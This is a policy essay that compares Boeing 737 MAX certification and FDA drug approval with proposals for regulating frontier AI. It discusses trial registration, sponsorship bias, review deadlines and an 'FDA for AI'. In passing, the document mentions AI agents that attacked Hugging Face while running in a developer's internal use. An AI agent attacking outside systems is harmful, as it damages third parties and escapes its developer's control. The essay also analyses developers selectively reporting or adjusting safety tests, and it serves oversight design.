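In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the authorised employees large manufacturers choose, and provide advisers these employees can speak to directly. Managers who interfere with the employees' work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

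These rules address the main failures in the MCAS case fairly precisely, but Boeing still pays the authorised employees. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised the supervision of these employees, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them. The panel warned that some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs.

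In 2021, two months after the act, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted whether the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's authorised employees. According to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the inspector general called for more than the FAA had already done. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

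The FAA also took back only one of Boeing's delegated powers, the right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. It did so for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after production defects. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to return this right in August 2023. The inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and that the decision on the 787 rested on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the plan stalled.

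In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) announced that the two had produced "comparable production quality findings". Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again issued the certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA still inspects and audits production, and Boeing still cannot approve the designs of new versions of the 737 MAX by itself.

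The alternating weeks allow an unusually direct comparison between officials and a company's own staff. Both groups inspected the same kinds of aircraft from the same production lines, so differences between the aircraft are unlikely to have hidden a difference between the inspectors. However, the FAA announced its conclusion without supporting figures, and Boeing knew that its performance would decide whether it got its powers back. Its inspectors had less reason to be strict when nobody was comparing them with officials. In 2017, an authorised employee knew that most 737 MAX aircraft lacked a working warning for disagreement between the two sensors, which the approved design required. The employee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft.

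The comparison also covered only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. The flaw in MCAS was in the design, so an inspector at the end of the production line would not have found it.

### Two readings of the 737 MAX

Critics of delegation argue that it let a commercial deadline shape a safety finding. Boeing was under heavy pressure to catch up with Airbus. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule. The email of June 2013 shows that Boeing employees considered the burden of closer scrutiny when they chose how to describe MCAS, and that a person who was supposed to represent the FAA accepted their choice.

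There is strong evidence that pressure affected what Boeing told the FAA. The evidence that it affected the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds is weaker, because that figure came from federal guidelines. Engineers with no deadline might have used it too, though they might also have taken the 2012 simulator result more seriously.

Defenders of delegation point to the safety record. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, a period with about 10.5 to 11 million commercial flights in the United States each year. Flying was clearly very safe under delegation, but the record doesn't show that delegation was the reason. Pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed, and many of the aircraft in use were older than the 2005 programme. The record also excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Boeing developed both the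 787 and the 737 MAX under the 2005 programme, and regulators grounded both, although the House committee does not blame delegation for all of their problems.

Defenders of delegation have a stronger argument when they say that the FAA could not have done the work alone, since an office of about 45 people could not have repeated the work of 1,500. But the FAA did not need to repeat all of it. By November 2016 it had kept 12 of the 91 tasks for itself, and a careful review of MCAS would have had to be one of them. To choose its tasks well, the FAA had to know which parts of the design were new and dangerous, and it depended largely on Boeing for that information. A regulator can delegate most of the testing and still catch the worst errors, but only if the company has to report unwelcome results and the regulator has enough experts to recognise their importance.

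### How AI differs

Aviation regulators know many of the ways an aircraft can fail and have detailed standards for most of them. They can require that a failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers have long records of how often parts break. Nobody has comparable failure rates for frontier models or an agreed list of the ways they can cause a disaster. An AI regulator that delegated testing would have less to check the developer's findings against and would find it harder to tell which tasks were routine enough to delegate. MCAS is the closest aviation case to AI in this respect because it was new software whose danger depended on how people would react to it.

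Aviation also has independent accident investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and serious incidents. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, it found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. The board cannot change the rules, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA has to respond. Under an international convention, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, so Indonesian and Ethiopian officials investigated the 737 MAX crashes.

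These investigators do not need the manufacturer's invitation, and they can examine decisions by managers and regulators. METR, which has called for deeper investigations of AI incidents, could examine the Hugging Face attack only on terms agreed with OpenAI. Aviation investigators also have flight recorders, which airliners must carry and are built to survive a crash. The equivalent records of an AI incident are mostly on the developer's own computers.

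Even a good investigation can come too late if the regulator waits for certainty before acting. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

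## Medicines, where makers run the trials and the state judges them

Drug companies do most of the testing of their own drugs, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, but their employees do not also act for the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks a company's data and decides whether it may sell the drug. An "FDA for AI" would divide the work on frontier models in the same way.

### How the FDA approves a drug

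1. Before giving a new drug to people, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. It can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. The company designs larger trials to show whether the drug works. FDA staff meet the company and comment on its plans.
3. The company registers with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. Each plan must state in advance exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data.
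4. The company pays for the trials and runs them, usually in hospitals and often through contractors. FDA inspectors can visit the sites and check the records.
5. The company applies for approval. It must report the results it obtained with the registered methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check its analysis.
6. FDA specialists in medicine, chemistry, statistics and other fields write assessments, and the agency approves or refuses the drug. It can require further studies once the drug is on sale.

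The company keeps close control of the evidence until it applies for approval. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. Good trial design limits what a company can do with this control. A random draw decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who got which until the trial ends.

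In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency assesses the application and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission decides. The agency has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses, and it didn't start a pilot to analyse individual patients' data itself until 2022. It is therefore less likely than the FDA to catch a mistake that shows up only in the raw data.

### Sponsored trials and favourable results

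Even under these rules, published trials tend to favour the company that paid for them. The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials. Research sponsored by the manufacturer was 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The first figure means that if 60 of 100 independent trials reported that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored trials would.

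The reviewers found that standard measures of trial quality, such as proper randomisation and blinding, did not explain the difference. They suggested that sponsors influence results in other ways, such as comparing a new drug with a poor dose of an old one, or reporting only some of the outcomes. A company can choose a poor dose for the comparison without breaking any rule or misstating any number.

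*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review also found sponsored studies less likely to detect harms. But the 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to confirm this.

Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. Companies abandon weak drugs early, so the ones that reach a large trial are more likely to work. This may help explain why, in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Trials with favourable results probably also attract more citations, which would raise both figures.

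### What the FDA saw and what journals published

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured one part of the problem directly in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They found 74 relevant trials, with 12,564 patients in total, in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. They then searched the medical journals for each trial and asked the manufacturers about any they could not find.

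| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 percent. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 were positive, or 51 percent. The published articles also made the drugs' average benefit look 32 percent larger than it was in the full data. The drugs still beat the placebo on average, so the FDA's approvals were not necessarily wrong. The study's data don't show whether the companies held back the missing trials or the journals rejected them.

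The researchers could count the missing trials only because the companies had registered them with the FDA before anyone knew the results. They could identify the 11 misleading articles because the FDA also had the trials' original plans. In nine of these articles, a more flattering result had replaced the planned main result, and a reader with only the article would have had no reason to suspect the change.

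The number of trials also affects what the FDA should conclude from a success. The agency has traditionally asked for two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking effective in any one trial, and the company runs two, both will succeed about once in 1,600 cases (0.025²). If the company runs ten and submits the best two, it will have two successes about once in 40 cases. A regulator that did not know about the other eight trials could not tell which the company had done. AI developers can select their results in the same way, and no regulator has a full list of their tests.

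However, the FDA's record helped doctors very little while it stayed in the agency's files. Turner and colleagues found the reviews of the four newer drugs on the FDA's website, but for the eight older ones they relied on copies that other researchers had obtained through freedom of information requests.

Publication has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants, compared with 3 of 36 negative or questionable trials of older ones. In 2007 Congress required companies to register most trials publicly and post the results. This may have contributed to the improvement, but the comparison does not measure how much.

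### Who pays the FDA

The FDA depends heavily on money from the companies it regulates. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge drug companies so that it could hire more reviewers and decide faster. In the 2025 fiscal year, these fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion it spent on reviewing drugs, or 77 percent, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In 1993 the share was 7 percent. Across everything the FDA regulates, including food and tobacco, fees make up about half of its 2026 budget, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

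The design of the fees removes some of the FDA's incentives to be lenient. A company pays when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists this charge as $4.68 million in 2026 for an application with clinical data. Most of the money comes from yearly fees on drugs already approved, but approving more drugs should not increase the FDA's income, because the law sets a target for total fee revenue and the agency adjusts its rates to meet it. A drug company also cannot switch to a more lenient American regulator, whereas a factory in Gujarat could switch auditors before the experiment there.

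The industry's influence comes instead from negotiating as a group. Every five years, it agrees to pay the fees in exchange for FDA performance goals, mainly deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) notes that Congress has generally accepted these agreements unchanged, and that some critics fear reliance on the fees could affect FDA scientists' impartiality. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. If Congress did not renew it, the FDA would lose most of its funding for drug reviews, so the agency has a strong reason to keep the industry reasonably satisfied.

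The industry defends the fees by arguing that they get medicines to patients sooner. BIO (2026), the trade association for biotechnology companies, says the fees have largely eliminated the "drug lag", in which Americans waited for drugs that patients elsewhere could already buy. Taxpayers could have paid for the extra reviewers instead, so faster approval is a reason to fund the FDA properly, whether or not the money comes from companies.

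### Whether deadlines make drugs less safe

The FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of applications within a fixed time, currently six months for urgently needed drugs and ten for most others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied how these deadlines affected the agency's decisions. Under the deadlines, an urgently needed drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. Approvals had no such peak before 1992.

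They then tracked 337 drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. If 5 percent of other drugs received one, about 15 percent of those approved near the deadline would. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, though this estimate depends on few cases because withdrawals are rare. The researchers suggest that staff under time pressure cut short the final discussions about warnings and how to manage a drug's risks.

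The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this research. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Daniel Carpenter corrected his figures in 2008 after the FDA pointed out errors, though he argued that the agency's own records also contained errors. In the corrected data, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the result noticeably.

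Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and difficult applications may take longer to review. But if that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline, which were part of the comparison group, should have had at least as many problems. The later study also accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. This is fairly good evidence that deadlines made some decisions worse. It does not show that deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also benefit from getting effective drugs earlier.

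The FDA also has reasons to be too slow. The public can see the victims of a dangerous drug and blame the agency for approving it, but the people who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify. Companies, patient groups and Congress push the agency to move faster. A public tester of AI would probably face similar pressures, though the push for speed would come from developers and from ministers who want economic growth. Its deadlines would also matter more than the FDA's if missing one allowed the developer to go ahead, as Gottheimer and Lawler's bill provides, because a drug company still has to wait when its review runs late.

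### Supporters and critics of an "FDA for AI"

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He said on a podcast that a company can't sell a drug it has invented until it convinces the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hatheway had also compared AI with drugs in May. The comparison appeals to both of them because a drug company has to prove its product safe before selling it.

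Other proposals copy only part of the FDA's role. Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests and a legal power to block or reverse a release. Amodei prefers the FAA as the regulatory model, though it relies on manufacturers' staff.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body in July, modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund it and the government would oversee it. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become compulsory. The body would test the models itself, whereas the FDA leaves testing to the manufacturer. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the idea.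 Later in July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body. In May 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

Critics doubt that anyone could run such a system well. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws to AI in each industry, and says he considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely. He finds it practical in principle to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Drug regulators can answer both questions because they can usually define a successful trial.

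### What AI testing lacks

Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA can agree on its endpoint, which is the outcome the trial measures, such as the change in patients' scores on a depression scale. No comparable agreement exists on which result shows that a frontier model is too dangerous to sell. The closest equivalent is an experiment that compares how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model, but regulators would still have to decide how much extra help is too much.

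Drug trials do not always measure the real benefit to patients either. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have reached the market through accelerated approval, which relies on a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate is easier to measure than the real benefit and should predict it. For example, a trial might measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether patients live longer. Most AI benchmarks are surrogates too. The FDA can require a later study to check whether patients really benefited from a drug, but nobody can run a trial to check whether a benchmark predicts a catastrophe.

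Drug trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is only a 26 percent chance that at least one case will appear in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug after approval and can withdraw it if enough patients are harmed. Waiting for harm to appear after release is tolerable for a rare side effect, but not for a rare disaster that could kill thousands of people at once.

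Every pill of an approved drug should contain the same substance in the same dose, and the company needs permission for important changes. An AI developer can update a model, its safeguards and its tools within days, so an AI regulator would have to decide which changes require new tests. It would also have to act before release, as the FDA can by stopping a trial before the first patient takes the drug. An equivalent for AI would need power over training and internal use, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

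A drug company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. No American agency has the legal power to refuse approval for a frontier model, so a developer can ignore officials who find its evidence inadequate.

An AI regulator would need staff and money as well. The FDA's drug reviews require the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff and cost about 175 times CAISI's $10 million. An AI regulator might not need to be that large, because there are far fewer frontier developers than drug companies. At the FDA's fee of $4.68 million per application, 21 applications a year would raise about $98 million, close to the $100 million that House Republicans have considered for CAISI.

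Supporters of approval also accept that it needs preparation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, lists several measures for governments to take before imposing such a system.

### What governments could copy now

Advance registration does not require a new approval agency. Before testing a model, the developer would tell a public body such as CAISI or AISI which version it will test, how hard it will try to draw out dangerous abilities, and which score would count as a warning. It would then have to report the results of every registered test. Anthropic's objection that fixed tests soon become outdated would still apply, but drug companies face a similar problem and may run additional analyses. An AI developer could also run additional analyses if it labelled them as such.

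Registration would be harder to enforce for AI. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, so a company would struggle to hide one. A developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, see a bad score, adjust the test and register the new version. The public body would need access to the developer's computing logs to catch this, or at least a law that penalises false statements to deter it.

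Developers could also hand over their full data, including every test transcript, the instructions, the scoring method and the exact model version. Government staff could then rescore a sample, much as FDA statisticians check a drug company's analysis. This would take less time and computing power than repeating all the tests, and it would expose faulty scoring and omitted results. Like repeat measurements, it would miss dangers that no test covered, so the government would still need to comment on the test plan beforehand and sometimes run its own tests.

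The FDA also publishes its reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves. CAISI and AISI could publish a similar document for each model they examine, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Even a list of the registered tests and their outcomes would let outsiders compare the developer's public claims with the full record, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants.
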